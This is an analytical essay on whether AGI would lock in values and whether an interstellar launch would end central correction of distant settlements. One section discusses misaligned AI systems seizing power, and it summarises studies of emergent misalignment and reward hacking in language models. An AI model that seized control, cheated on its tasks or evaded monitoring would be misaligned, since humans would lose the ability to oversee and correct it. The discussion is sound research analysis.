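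MacAskill adds that people in power have tried to entrench their values throughout history. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them. Mary I of England burned Protestants, and a few years later Elizabeth I executed Catholics and outlawed the Mass. The English case is the weaker evidence because Elizabeth undid Mary's work. It shows that rulers commonly want to suppress rivals, but not that they want to bind themselves forever.

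AGI could also give rulers a more immediate motive to make society stable. If AI systems think much faster than people, wars and shifts of power may come faster too. If they came a hundred times faster, a government with a 1% yearly chance of violent overthrow at today's pace would have a 63% chance of being overthrown in any calendar year. Even rulers who only wanted to live to old age would have to make society far more stable than it is now. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that much of the work, such as setting up continuous vetting of essential AI systems, would come at the start. Extending the protection from a lifetime to many thousands of years might then take little extra effort, although they allow that the effort could instead rise as the period gets longer.

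This seems like a good argument that people will build the machinery. It is less convincing about how they will use it, since a ruler can secure forty years of safety without locking in anything that happens afterwards. This objection is weaker if rulers live much longer, because one who expects to live for a million years has a selfish reason to plan for all of them. MacAskill also thinks that the people most likely to become global dictators are more prone than average to sadism and psychopathy, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. For suffering risks, a small chance that such a person decides how the machinery is used could matter more than everyone else's preferences.

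### Rivals who bind each other

Even a group that wants lock-in may not be strong enough to impose it. MacAskill expects one country or coalition to pull far ahead, because a small lead could become decisive when AI capabilities grow at an ever-increasing rate. If that doesn't happen, rivals might agree on an outcome and have AI systems enforce it.

Agreements between rivals often fail because neither side can promise to keep them after the balance of power shifts. Suppose two powers are dividing resources worth 100, and a war would destroy 20. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from fighting, so both prefer an equal split. But if both know that the first power will have an 80% chance of winning in ten years, it will then expect 64 from a war and accept nothing less, which leaves at most 36 for the second power. If both care only about the division in ten years, the second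 power does better to fight now and expect 40, even though both would have preferred the equal split.

An enforcer that both sides had designed and armed could hold the first power to the original deal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that groups with serious disagreements could build AI systems to pursue a compromise between their interests in this way. Lock-in therefore doesn't require a winner, but treaties won't necessarily be permanent. Countries that only want to avoid a war could include an expiry date, and MacAskill himself says the desirable treaties need not last indefinitely.

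### Stability that nobody plans

Values might also stop changing without any global decision. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe four conditions that could together have this effect: technology has stopped advancing, people no longer age, anyone can cheaply align an AI with any goal, and AI systems gather resources and defend themselves equally well regardless of their final goals. New inventions and new generations would then no longer shift values, and no set of values would have an advantage over the rest. The three call this combination of conditions "not very unlikely".

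Karnofsky writes that digital people could multiply until a region of space held as many as it could support. If none of them died, there would be no room for a new generation with different ideas. MacAskill describes how individuals could also lock in their own values once they can edit their beliefs and preferences. A religious zealot might choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party loyalist might do the same to prove his loyalty. Social pressure could push ordinary people to make their disgust at some unpopular view permanent. MacAskill also recalls Max Planck's idea that science advances as older scientists die. If moral progress works that way too, it could stop when people choose not to die, or design children who agree with them.

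This kind of stability would fix the mix of values without making everyone agree. If people indifferent to suffering held 2% of all resources when change stopped, they might hold 2% forever. In a civilization of ten billion star systems, that would be 200 million systems.

None of this has to happen when AGI arrives, since technology might take much longer to mature. A more general argument is that if a civilization has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. Karnofsky argues that a society must keep rejecting lock-in to avoid it, but may make it permanent by favouring it for only a few years. If the chance is one in 10,000 per year, lock-in has a 63% probability within 10,000 years and is practically certain within 100,000. But if the first interstellar launch came 500 years after AGI, the probability of lock-in before the launch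 would be only about 5%. The argument therefore supports eventual lock-in much better than lock-in at AGI.

### Values that change with learning

How far the arrival of AGI would fix values by itself depends on whether an AGI's goals are separate from the rest of its thinking. If designers could keep the two separate, each AGI would keep its values by default, unless those values included a willingness to accept correction. If the two are mixed together, as they seem to be in humans, keeping values stable may require resets and supervision that someone has to decide to pay for, so the more humanlike AGI is, the less its arrival would settle.

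The economist Robin Hanson doubts that separation is likely. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a response to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects that immortality is far from enough to keep values stable. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't die either, but people revise it and it "consistently rots".

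These examples refute the claim that a mind which never dies will never change. They are weaker evidence that an institution would change if it could restart its founders. Firms change partly because staff leave and their replacements want other things, and no firm can consult a fresh copy of its founder. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Hanson's post without answering it at length, but its methods for preventing drift supply what he found missing. The only part of his objection that remains is that nobody has shown those methods to work.

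Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also argue that humans are a poor guide to how much AI values must drift. Human values change with hunger, age and social pressure, probably because such changes helped our ancestors reproduce. Developers who understood how training forms an AI's goals could leave out most of these tendencies. The AI's values could still drift in response to new information and arguments.

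Copying human minds would avoid some difficulties but create others, such as conflict among the copies. MacAskill's example of a Stalin who fills the government with copies of himself assumes that the copies cooperate. But humans care about themselves in particular, so each copy might want to be the one in charge. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise this problem for brain emulations in general, and expect newly designed AI systems to allow more control.

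### Values that change through competition

Hanson thinks MacAskill conflates two ways values could stop changing. In one, a power with stable values takes over the world. In the other, no one is in charge, and the values that spread best gradually become the most common through competition. He finds the first plausible only if a single AI improves itself so quickly that it outgrows everyone else ("foom"), which he doubts. He adds that even a ruler of all of Earth's civilization would probably face competition from aliens in about a billion years. That is a stronger objection to the claim that values could be fixed forever than to the claim that fixing them is dangerous, because a billion years of misery would still be an s-risk.

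Even slow competition can change which values control most resources. Suppose a group that values growth for its own sake starts with one millionth of all resources, and its holdings grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. It would own half the total after about 1,400 years. With an advantage of 0.1 percentage points, this would take about 14,000 years. Both are short times for a civilization that might last millions of years, so the mix of values when AGI arrives could be a poor predictor of the eventual mix.

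The usual answer is that a patient agent can do whatever an agent that values growth does, and use the resources it gains later. *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, discusses this answer, which Paul Christiano named the strategy-stealing assumption. A utilitarian and an AI that wants paperclips could gather resources in the same way and differ only in what they eventually make. If every agent can do this, values stop affecting who wins, and competition no longer changes values.

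Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well be false. Some agents might burn a whole galaxy's resources to reach the next one 1% faster, which nobody who wanted to use those resources would do. He calls such agents "locusts", and coordination can't help with them because they want to waste the resources. Other agents might save effort by not caring whether their successors share their values. And if the most competitive strategy involves a lot of suffering, agents that care about the suffering will be at a disadvantage to those that don't consider it.

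Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. They would still need intelligence to build spaceships, and consciousness might come with it. He treats this as a possible reason to be less gloomy, but it also raises the risk of suffering, because unconscious machines could not suffer.

Preventing such competition requires someone powerful enough to forbid certain kinds of agents, and that power is itself dangerous. MacAskill accepts in his book that we may have to lock in some institutions to avoid a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a central power able to limit competition would make values converge much faster than competition would, and that MacAskill overlooks this risk in his own proposals. In his later essay, MacAskill does treat concentrated power as a danger, noting that a world government would lack the outside pressure that has often forced regimes to change, but he does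 not resolve the dilemma.

Hanson seems right that AGI needn't end competition, but continued competition doesn't guarantee an open future either. Karnofsky distinguishes three possibilities, which are lock-in by governments, predictable competition, and a future that remains unpredictable. He thinks the third might need deliberate protection. Competition could also end once every region had an owner, if territory were much easier to defend than to take. The outcome would then depend on who had grown fastest before the boundaries became fixed.

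### When alignment fails

Lock-in by an AI institution depends on solving the alignment problem, which may not happen in time. If it doesn't, the likely result is an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain power over humanity and keep it. A takeover would be a lock-in event in at least one respect, because humans would permanently lose their influence over the future.

An AI takeover need not fix the values of the new rulers. An AI that had escaped human control would face its own alignment problem whenever it built a successor, and it might do no better than we did. Several AI systems might also seize power together and then compete. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman leave open whether stable institutions would be possible after a takeover. Alignment could also fail without a takeover, if AI systems were too unreliable to guard a constitution but too weak or too closely watched to seize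 power.

Still, the possibility of takeover weakens the objection considerably. Suppose alignment has a 60% chance of success, and lock-in follows success 40% of the time. If alignment fails, takeover follows 70% of the time, and the new rulers' values become permanent in half of those cases. The total probability of lock-in is then 38%, with 24 percentage points from successful alignment and 14 from takeover. If alignment had only a 30% chance of success, the total would be about 37%. With these numbers, a lower chance of alignment hardly changes the probability of lock-in but makes the new rulers' values much more likely to be the ones that last.

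Experiments show that training can change a language model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to a selected set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that users asked for insecure code for a security class. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways. Safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in chats, but some misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent.

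Today's training methods don't reliably give models the intended values, and a model's good conduct in one setting is weak evidence of how it will behave in another. But these models are very different from an institution that resets and cross-checks its AI systems, so their failures can't show that such an institution would fail too.

Good test results wouldn't prove the opposite. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A system with even odds of lasting a million years needs a yearly chance of failure below one in 1.4 million. To establish that, testers would need to observe about 4.2 million system-years without a failure, in conditions that resembled everything the system would ever face. That much confidence would have to come mainly from understanding how the system works internally. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman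 note that a team at OpenAI understood a small part of a neural network in great detail, with a lot of work. They suggest that many copies of an AGI might one day do the same for a whole network.

### An order that stays open to revision

The founders of an AGI-run order could choose to let its values change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that preventing revolutions does not require preventing elections. An AI police force could stop every coup and still obey a new government, or adopt a new definition of cruelty, if voters chose one. AGI would then fix the procedure for changing values but leave the values undecided. This would still take many of the same methods as a stricter lock-in, because the AI systems would have to keep following the procedure.

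One version of this idea is the long reflection, a period in which a civilization that is safe from catastrophe settles moral questions before taking irreversible steps. MacAskill's book suggests that many centuries of this would be worthwhile. Hanson doubts that deliberation has been an important cause of moral change, and so doubts that it will be in the future. According to a comment on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, he would rather accept some drift than have a civilization so cautious that it stays away from other stars for a billion years. In the same discussion, a commenter replies that it is worth waiting until we can judge which changes would be good, and that a civilization with a billion years ahead of it has time for more than ten years of thought.

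A political order that is open to change has to protect that openness. If there were a 1% chance each century that a majority voted to abolish the amendment procedure, the procedure would have only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 years. Founders could forbid that amendment, but this would lock something in. They would also have to decide who may vote, which is hard when a faction can make a million copies of one supporter. If they gave each copy a vote, the faction could take over legally. If they allowed no digital votes, the beings most at risk of mass suffering might have no say in preventing it.

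### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers could achieve lock-in gradually, though the objections so far treat it as something that succeeds or fails around the time AGI arrives. In what MacAskill calls lock-in escape velocity, rulers use each period of security to prepare one twice as long, so they do not need a single decisive moment. They can also widen what they control over time, at first only keeping themselves in office and later fixing particular laws.

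Whether a regime can last forever depends on how fast its risk of losing power falls. If the risk were the same in every round, the regime would certainly fall eventually. But suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years and halves with each round, to 5% over the next twenty years and 2.5% over the following forty. The regime then has about an 81% chance of lasting forever. AGI might make it possible to reduce the risk this quickly, but its arrival doesn't ensure that this happens.

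The successful case has no natural date for the point of no return:

| Time since taking power | Chance of keeping it forever |
|---|---|
| 0 years | 81% |
| 10 years | 90% |
| 30 years | 95% |
| 70 years | 98% |
| 150 years | 99% |

The outcome would count as settled on the first day if the threshold were 80%, but only after thirty years if it were 95%, and nothing special happens on either date.

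The process could also begin before AGI. MacAskill thinks a regime could probably reach escape velocity already, because one that takes power now may still hold it when the technology for permanent control appears. Its early years would then have determined the outcome, even though it could not have lasted without the later technology. If AGI took centuries to arrive, an entrenched government would have to survive much longer on older methods, and judging by past governments, few would. AGI therefore remains central to the argument even if the point of no return comes earlier.

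The rulers would also have to control launches in every round. If an independent group left for another star during the second round, the rulers might keep growing more secure at home while losing control of the future as a whole.

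## Why light-speed limits would end central correction after a launch

The case for treating the first interstellar launch as the point of no return has four premises:

1. The first settlement can found others without further help from home.
2. Correcting a settlement means observing it, deciding what to do and acting, and neither the news nor the response can travel faster than light.
3. Settlements that are cut off from each other come to hold different values.
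4. Nobody at home can restore control by force.

If all four are true, a single launch could eventually fill a galaxy with settlements that no authority can stop from causing suffering. The speed limit is about as certain as anything in physics. The rest are forecasts, and some of them matter less to the argument than they first seem to.

### From one settlement to many

A settlement at another star would get energy from the star and raw material from its asteroids and planets. Building industry would be the difficult part, and it could take human settlers a very long time. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites an estimate that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least a century to set up, and Mars is only months away. A human outpost at another star might need spare parts from home for generations. During that time, people at home could influence it by threatening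 to stop sending them.

With AGI, a settlement wouldn't need supplies. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill describes small craft that carry an AGI and tiny general-purpose robots, which build an industrial base when they arrive. He estimates that minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send such craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to all the galaxies outside it. A settlement that surrounded its own star with a Dyson swarm would have a similar amount of energy available.

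The settled region would then grow about as fast as ships can fly, because reproduction would hardly limit the expansion. If the number of settlements doubled every thousand years, there would be more than 100 billion after 37,000 years, roughly the number of stars in the galaxy. Even light takes longer than that to cross the Milky Way, about 100,000 years.

The first premise seems right for any interstellar launch, because the definition requires a craft that can send out further craft. It is less clear when anyone will be able to build such a craft.

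### How long a correction takes

If a settlement at distance d starts doing something terrible, the time until home can stop it is at least

T = d/c + D + d/v

where c is the speed of light, D is the time home takes to decide, and v is the speed of whatever it sends back. A radio message travels at c. If the settlers ignore the message, home has to send a ship, which is slower. The table gives T in years, assuming that home decides instantly.

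| Destination | Distance (light-years) | Message | Ship at 25% of light speed | Ship at 10% of light speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.4 | 8.8 | 22 | 48 |
| Gliese 581 | 20.4 | 41 | 102 | 224 |
| Far side of the galaxy | 50,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 | 550,000 |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million | 5 million | 12.5 million | 27.5 million |

These delays would feel much longer to fast digital minds. A society that ran 1,000 times faster than humans would live through 8,800 subjective years while a message travelled home from Alpha Centauri and a reply came back. That is longer than all of recorded history, so the government that received the order might have nothing in common with the one that caused the harm. If the number of suffering minds also doubled every calendar year, there would be about 450 times as many when the order arrived.

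Slow messages haven't always prevented government. The Space Review's *Astropolitics and the post-Earth economy* describes how runners carried word of the new moon out from Jerusalem, and how distant communities learned to live with approximation. But there seems to be a limit to the delay a state can tolerate. Joseph Gottlieb's *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* reports an analysis by Kohler of the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, which suggests that a government canLive with one-way message times of about three months and army journeys of about six. Gottlieb concludes that the governable region extends roughly six light-months from its centre, though the limit for messages would make it three. Mars is well inside either limit, but the nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away. Even a hypothetical warp drive that travelled 50% faster than light would take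 nearly three years to get there.

Four empires are a small sample, and their limits partly reflect how long human officials live and stay loyal. An institution run by AI systems that don't age might wait nine years for an answer as easily as a Roman emperor waited a few months. If the settlers also lived at human speed, home could perhaps govern Alpha Centauri loosely, by appointing a governor and judging the results later. This wouldn't help victims during the delay, but it would stop the abuse from lasting forever. Across the galaxy, the delays would be so long that correction would be practically useless.

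Correction may be impossible between distant galaxies because the expansion of the universe carries them apart. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), if a civilization's net expansion speed is above 26% of the speed of light, signals from most of the volume it finally occupies will never reach the home galaxy, so no one at home could learn that something had gone wrong in those regions.

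The home civilization could also receive light from a settlement without knowing what happens in it. A telescope might detect the waste heat of a Dyson swarm from many light-years away, but computers running happy minds could give off the same heat as computers running miserable ones. The home civilization would have to trust the settlers' reports or have its own inspectors there.

### Whether isolated settlements grow apart

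*Space colonization and suffering risks* (Phil Torres, *Futures*, 2018) argues that light-speed limits would end central correction after a launch. Torres summarised the case in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (*Nautilus*, 2018). Each planet or artificial habitat would expose its inhabitants to different evolutionary pressures, so new species would emerge, as they do on islands. People would speed this up by altering their own bodies and brains. Languages, religions and governments would diverge too, until some populations could barely communicate. Some might doubt that others were conscious at all, and so feel no obligation to them.

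Torres expects this to lead to war through the security dilemma. If one settlement doesn't trust another, it builds defences. The other can't tell whether these are part of a plan to attack, so it arms itself too. Both may want peace and still end up in an arms race, and each may come to think it safer to strike first.

The 17th-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought that people could escape this kind of trap by submitting to a "Leviathan", a state powerful enough to keep everyone in order. Torres thinks a cosmic Leviathan would fail because its police and courts couldn't coordinate over such distances. A police force that took three weeks to respond to a robbery would be of little use, and this one could take decades. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because with possibly billions of species, the victim of an attack might not know whom to retaliate against, and a first strike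 with a powerful enough weapon might leave nobody to retaliate.

John Danaher's *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2018) sets out Torres's reasoning step by step and notes that the conclusion is modest. If peace requires a Leviathan and nobody can build one, then settlers can't rule out a catastrophic war, but it doesn't follow that such a war is likely. Torres also considers theories that democracies or trading partners can keep the peace without a world government, and replies that nothing guarantees the settlements will be democracies or trade with each other. This is true, but it again shows only that war is possible. Torres nevertheless draws a strong practical conclusion, that every second of delay in settling space is "immensely desirable".

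Danaher objects that isolation should make war less likely. In Hobbes's trap, rivals compete for the same scarce resources, but settlements around different stars have their own. People who hardly ever hear from neighbours 200 light-years away have little reason to fight them. Cirkovic (2018), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, also considers Torres's Hobbesian picture largely flawed, though he agrees that any strategy for space should take suffering risks into account. He worries that people will take such arguments too seriously and delay or prevent a flourishing future. By contrast, *Colder Wars* argues that mutually assured destruction won't work in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost certain.

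Danaher's objection seems strong when applied to war, but mass suffering doesn't require a war. A settlement that had stopped believing its digital workers were conscious could mistreat them for a million years without threatening anyone else. The isolation that kept its neighbours safe would also make them unlikely to notice or intervene. Danaher asks why he should care what such distant neighbours are doing. Anyone who wants to prevent astronomical suffering should care because those neighbours might be torturing someone.

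Torres's account of divergence is weaker for settlements run by AI. Natural selection needs inherited variation, and error-corrected copies of the same mind don't vary. The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* for keeping an institution faithful, such as restarting the original AI to judge hard cases, would work as well at another star as on Earth, if they work at all. Each settlement could hold the same values for millions of years without communicating with home. Whether settlements drift apart therefore depends on whether those who launch them have these methods and use them.

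But central correction would fail even if settlements never drifted. Suppose home sends out a billion identical settlements whose shared constitution classes a certain kind of mind as unconscious, and discovers a thousand years later that these minds are in agony. The settlements would all be making the same mistake, and home would need tens of thousands of years to tell the farthest ones. The settlements might also have orders to ignore such messages. Divergence makes it more likely that a good civilization will have some bad settlements, but it isn't what prevents home from correcting them.

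### Whether force could restore control

If the settlers won't listen, the home civilization could try to force them to comply. Its chances depend on whether war between star systems is defence-dominant, meaning that territory takes far fewer resources to hold than to capture.

One argument for defence concerns braking. As a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) explains, an invading fleet has to slow down when it arrives. Machinery at home can help it to accelerate, but it can't count on anything at the other end to help it stop, so it has to carry its own braking fuel and accelerate that too. The rocket equation gives the cost. If a ship cruises at speed v and its engine expels exhaust at speed u, then

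launch mass ÷ arrival mass = e^(v/u)

With exhaust at 5% of the speed of light, a ship that cruises at 10% needs to set out with about 7.4 tonnes for every tonne that arrives. At 20%, it needs about 55 tonnes. The same ratios apply to settlers, but they can send something very small to an empty system and build the rest there. An invasion force has to arrive strong enough to defeat the industry of a whole star system. A missile doesn't need to slow down, so destroying a settlement takes far fewer resources than occupying it.

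That passage is about war between galaxies. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation, similarly imagines two neighbouring civilizations that each command every star in their own galaxy and have nothing useful left to invent. But if the home civilization tried to discipline a young settlement, the two sides would be unequal and could be far closer together. Andromeda is more than half a million times farther away than Alpha Centauri, and a laser beam spreads out as it travels, so a weapon that is useless between galaxies might be dangerous between neighbouring stars.

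Jordan Stone has taken both sides on this question. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, published in June 2025, Stone favoured offence and called this a minority view. Stone's main reason was that destructive power has always exceeded the ability to protect or build. Countries took thousands of years to create, and nuclear weapons could destroy any of them within an hour. Stone also could not think of a defence against self-replicating probes that study a target's defences and redesign themselves to overcome them.

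Stone later estimated the balance at about 1:5 in favour of defence, and thought that it could be as high as 1:20. A ratio of 1:5 means that if an attacker spends the whole output of its Dyson swarm on an assault, a defender with an equal star needs to spend only a fifth of its own. Stone gave several reasons:

- A cloud of debris around the system would absorb the first shots and warn the defender about the rest.
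- The defender can respond immediately with energy and material close at hand, while the attacker has to send everything across interstellar space.
- An attacker 100 light-years away can't know what defences its weapons will meet, and has to wait a century after they hit to learn whether they worked.
- Repairing a swarm is probably cheaper than bombarding it.
- The attacker has to hold the system afterwards, and the defender may have ships waiting outside to retake it.

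The two positions differ partly because Stone's earlier argument is about destroying a civilization, while the later one is about taking over its star. Either might be enough for someone who wants to end mass suffering. If a settlement were running a vast torture chamber, destroying the settlement would stop the torture. But it would also kill everyone there, including any who might have gone on to live good lives, and the home civilization would have to decide using old information.

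Stone also reversed the order in which defence and offence have the advantage. In June 2025, Stone suggested that settled star systems might favour defence at first, then offence once civilizations could use the full power of a star. In the later account, newly arrived craft are vulnerable, and a system becomes hard to take once it has a basic Dyson swarm, perhaps 20 years after the settlers arrive. The later order seems more plausible, since new arrivals haven't had time to build anything. It would leave only a brief period in which force could work. If settlers at Alpha Centauri began to do something terrible on the day they landed, a ship sent in response at a quarter of light speed would get there 22 years later, so only a ship already on its way could arrive in time.

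A ratio of 1:5 would still leave a settlement vulnerable to a large coalition. If military power simply adds up, a system that devotes its whole output to defence can hold off about five equal attackers. A hundred systems acting together could overwhelm it if each devoted little more than a twentieth of its output to the attack, or about a fifth if the ratio were 1:20. Defence dominance would therefore prevent home from subduing a settlement of equal size, but not a large, loyal majority from subduing a lone offender. The majority would have to agree on a plan by exchanging messages across the same distances, and it would have to remain a majority, which depends on whether values diverge.

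Torres's fear of war in space is most convincing if attack is easy, because then every settlement has a reason to strike first. The other main worry, that nobody will be able to rescue the victims of a cruel settlement, is most convincing if defence is easy, because easy defence would protect the worst regimes, though it should also make wars rarer.

### How the first owners might keep the stars

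In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill draws a different conclusion from defence dominance. He argues that if star systems are easy enough to defend, whoever gets them first could keep them indefinitely. Owners might later sell systems or give them away, but who ends up with them would still depend heavily on who got them first.

This route to permanence doesn't require settlements to lose touch or grow apart. Even if every settlement sends home honest reports and listens to the replies, the owners of a star system will carry on as before if they like what they are doing and nobody can take the system from them.

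MacAskill considers several ways to divide the stars. Under finders keepers, the groups with the most power when widespread settlement begins would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at that moment. A more principled procedure might do better, but a mistake in its design could last as long as the owners did.

Finders keepers would also reward speed. Suppose two groups leave at the same time, one at 50% of the speed of light and the other at 51%. The faster group would reach a system 510 light-years away roughly 20 years earlier. If a 20-year lead is enough to make a system defensible, the faster group could take and keep every system beyond that distance, which is nearly the whole galaxy. Stone doubts that a first mover would arrive more than a few years ahead of its rival. That may be right for nearby stars, but the same small difference in speed produces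 a larger lead over longer distances. The winner might care a great deal about suffering or not at all, but such a race would favour the "locusts" that Carlsmith describes.

An allocation could also help reduce suffering. If people who abhorred cruelty held most star systems, defence dominance would protect them from conquest by those who didn't. But it would also protect any cruel owners, however few.

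Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, counts the permanent loss of global coordination as a lock-in event. That loss could come just as early, because a world with AGI but no dominant institution could lose its chance to create one when the first few independent groups leave.

### What would have to be in place before departure

Stone's answer is to have a system of government ready before anyone leaves. *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* lists six conditions for it:

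1. It can spread ahead of civilization, or at least along with it, everywhere civilization can reach.
2. Nobody can overthrow, manipulate, sidestep or avoid it.
3. It knows every possible route to astronomical suffering or to a catastrophe that could destroy a galactic civilization.
4. It can observe any activity that might lead to either.
5. It has the power to stop anyone from causing them.
6. It can find emerging alien civilizations and either integrate itself into them or work with them to keep meeting the other conditions.

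Stone says that being able to know everything, see everything and prevent anything basically describes God, and suggests that a superintelligence might be needed before interstellar settlement begins. Getting around the light-speed delays would probably require many superintelligences that act independently but coordinate.

This would solve the delay problem by giving up central correction. A guardian stationed in each system could observe, decide and act within hours, since light takes only about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune. But it would enforce rules written before departure, including any mistakes about which minds can suffer, and corrections from home would arrive no faster than before. Stone's third condition is therefore the hardest to meet, because it requires a civilization to fully understand how suffering arises before the first ship leaves. A civilization that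 stayed within reach of correction could learn as it went.

Stone admits that the plan sounds very authoritarian, and hopes that a long reflection beforehand would either settle the questions about freedom or turn up an alternative. One alternative is to stay at home and expand only in digital worlds, using physical space just for resources. Another possibility is that our descendants become so wise that none of them would ever start a catastrophe. Stone also raises the idea of a back door that would allow a galaxy-ending catastrophe if the system failed to prevent astronomical suffering. The back door seems hard to reconcile with the second condition, because anyone who wanted to destroy the galaxy for other reasons would try to use it too.

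Peppiatt's *The Case Against The Stars*, a 2026 book written during an internship at the Center for Reducing Suffering, argues that we should not do something now if it is effectively irreversible, carries a non-negligible risk of catastrophe that we can't reliably prevent, and could wait without the loss of comparable benefits. Peppiatt thinks that founding self-sufficient, autonomous colonies and seeding other planets with life both meet this description. This argument doesn't require a government with godlike powers, only that settlers wait until someone has shown that safeguards against mass suffering work.

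The claim that settlement can wait without much loss is the most doubtful step. If a catastrophe on Earth wiped out humanity during the delay, the benefits of settlement would be lost for good. Peppiatt's reasoning supports a delay of a few centuries better than an indefinite one, since the Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years and most of the galaxy will still be there.

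Waiting would also require someone to stop everyone else from leaving. Stone accepts that an authority may have to actively prevent interstellar missions until a suitable system of government exists. This authority would need to watch every group in the solar system that could build a ship, but it would be within light-hours of anything it had to stop.

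## Whether a launched mission can be overtaken, updated or bound in advance

If a mission leaves for another star before anyone has agreed on safeguards, people at home might still be able to overtake it with a faster one or send it new instructions. If they can't, the outcome depends on the values its builders gave it.

### Overtaking a slow craft

A craft that travels a distance d at speed v1 arrives after a time d/v1. A follower that leaves a time w later, at a higher speed v2, arrives w + d/v2 after the first departure. The follower gets there first if

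w < d(1/v1 − 1/v2)

Alpha Centauri is 4.4 light-years away. A craft at 10% of the speed of light takes 44 years to get there, and one at 90% takes just under five, so the faster craft can leave up to about 39 years later and still arrive first. The table gives this maximum delay for other speeds, and for a destination on the far side of the galaxy.

| First craft | What follows it | Window at 4.4 light-years | Window at 50,000 light-years |
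|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of light speed | Ship at 90% | 142 years | 1.6 million years |
| 10% | Ship at 90% | 39 years | 444,000 years |
| 50% | Ship at 90% | 3.9 years | 44,000 years |
| 99% | Radio message | 16 days | 505 years |

The top row is probably the most realistic for a launch with early technology. Beckstead, who reviewed the feasibility of interstellar settlement for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, notes that Voyager 1 would need over 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star. The engineer Robert Zubrin told him that technologies known to be physically possible could reach a few percent of the speed of light. Energy is a large obstacle. The writer Charles Stross estimated that bringing a two-tonne craft to 10% of the speed of light would take at least 10^18 joules, about five days of the world's electricity production in 2007. By his estimate, stopping it would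 take as much again.

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Stone concedes that the first departure might not be the point of no return if it is a mission of this kind, launched in the next couple of decades. In reply to a commenter, Stone added that a civilization with superintelligent AI would almost certainly be able to catch up with such a mission. Stone would still rather avoid interstellar travel until the problems of governing it are solved, but calls this a personal preference more than a strong opinion.

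The follower must also be able to act when it arrives. If a basic Dyson swarm takes about 20 years to build and makes a system hard to take, a ship travelling at 90% of the speed of light can leave up to 19 years after one travelling at 10% and still have its swarm ready when the slower settlers arrive. The settlers would have little choice but to negotiate, since they probably couldn't carry enough fuel to stop and then go somewhere else. A fast ship that leaves 39 to 59 years after them would arrive second, but before they had finished a swarm of their own. Human settlers would probably build more slowly than machines, which would give the follower more time.

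Overtaking is a good safeguard against a launch with early technology but almost useless against one with mature technology, because nothing can go much faster than a craft already close to the speed of light. It also requires people at home to know where the first craft is going, which settlers who want to escape would have good reason to hide.

### Sending new instructions

A radio message can overtake any craft, but sixteen days is hardly enough for a government to notice a mistake, agree on a correction and send it. The window is much longer for more distant targets. If a craft left for the Andromeda galaxy at 99% of the speed of light, people at home would have about 25,000 years to change their minds and send a message that arrived before it, as long as they didn't need to see what the settlement does.

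A message that arrives late can still limit the damage. If a new settlement at Alpha Centauri needs 20 years to build its swarm, it can't launch large numbers of craft before then. A correction sent within about 20 years of the original departure could stop a bad settlement from founding thousands more, if the settlement accepts it.

The small craft that MacAskill describes in his essay for Forethought would also build an array of radio telescopes to receive further instructions. A craft that builds the telescopes first and then waits will have done almost nothing that people at home could regret. But if it first builds factories and fills them with digital minds, those minds may have suffered for years before the first instruction arrives. People at home can shorten the wait by timing a message to reach the system just after the craft does, but they then have to write it without knowing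 what the craft has found.

Home also needs a way to enforce the instructions it sends. Human settlers could ignore an order to free their digital workers, whereas an AI built to obey home would carry it out without any threat of force. The means of enforcement therefore have to travel with the craft, either as AI systems built to follow home's instructions or as guards that can make everyone else follow them. Home can't add either later by radio, because settlers who reject its orders would also reject an order to accept enforcement.

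A mission that obeys orders from home becomes dangerous if the wrong people get control of the transmitter. Suppose a tyrant has a one-in-10,000 chance of seizing it each year. The chance of this happening is only about 0.04% during a 4.4-year flight to Alpha Centauri, but more than 99% during a 50,000-year flight to the far side of the galaxy. Digital signatures would help against impostors, but they only prove that the sender holds the right key, and a tyrant who captured the government would probably capture the key too.

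A channel to nearby stars could therefore be a useful safeguard, but one that stayed open for a hundred thousand years might be worse than none. The exception would be a channel run by an extremely stable home institution, like the ones in *AGI and Lock-in*. Such an institution could keep its values fixed and still send corrections about matters of fact, such as which minds can suffer. Updating distant missions safely seems to require something close to lock-in at home.

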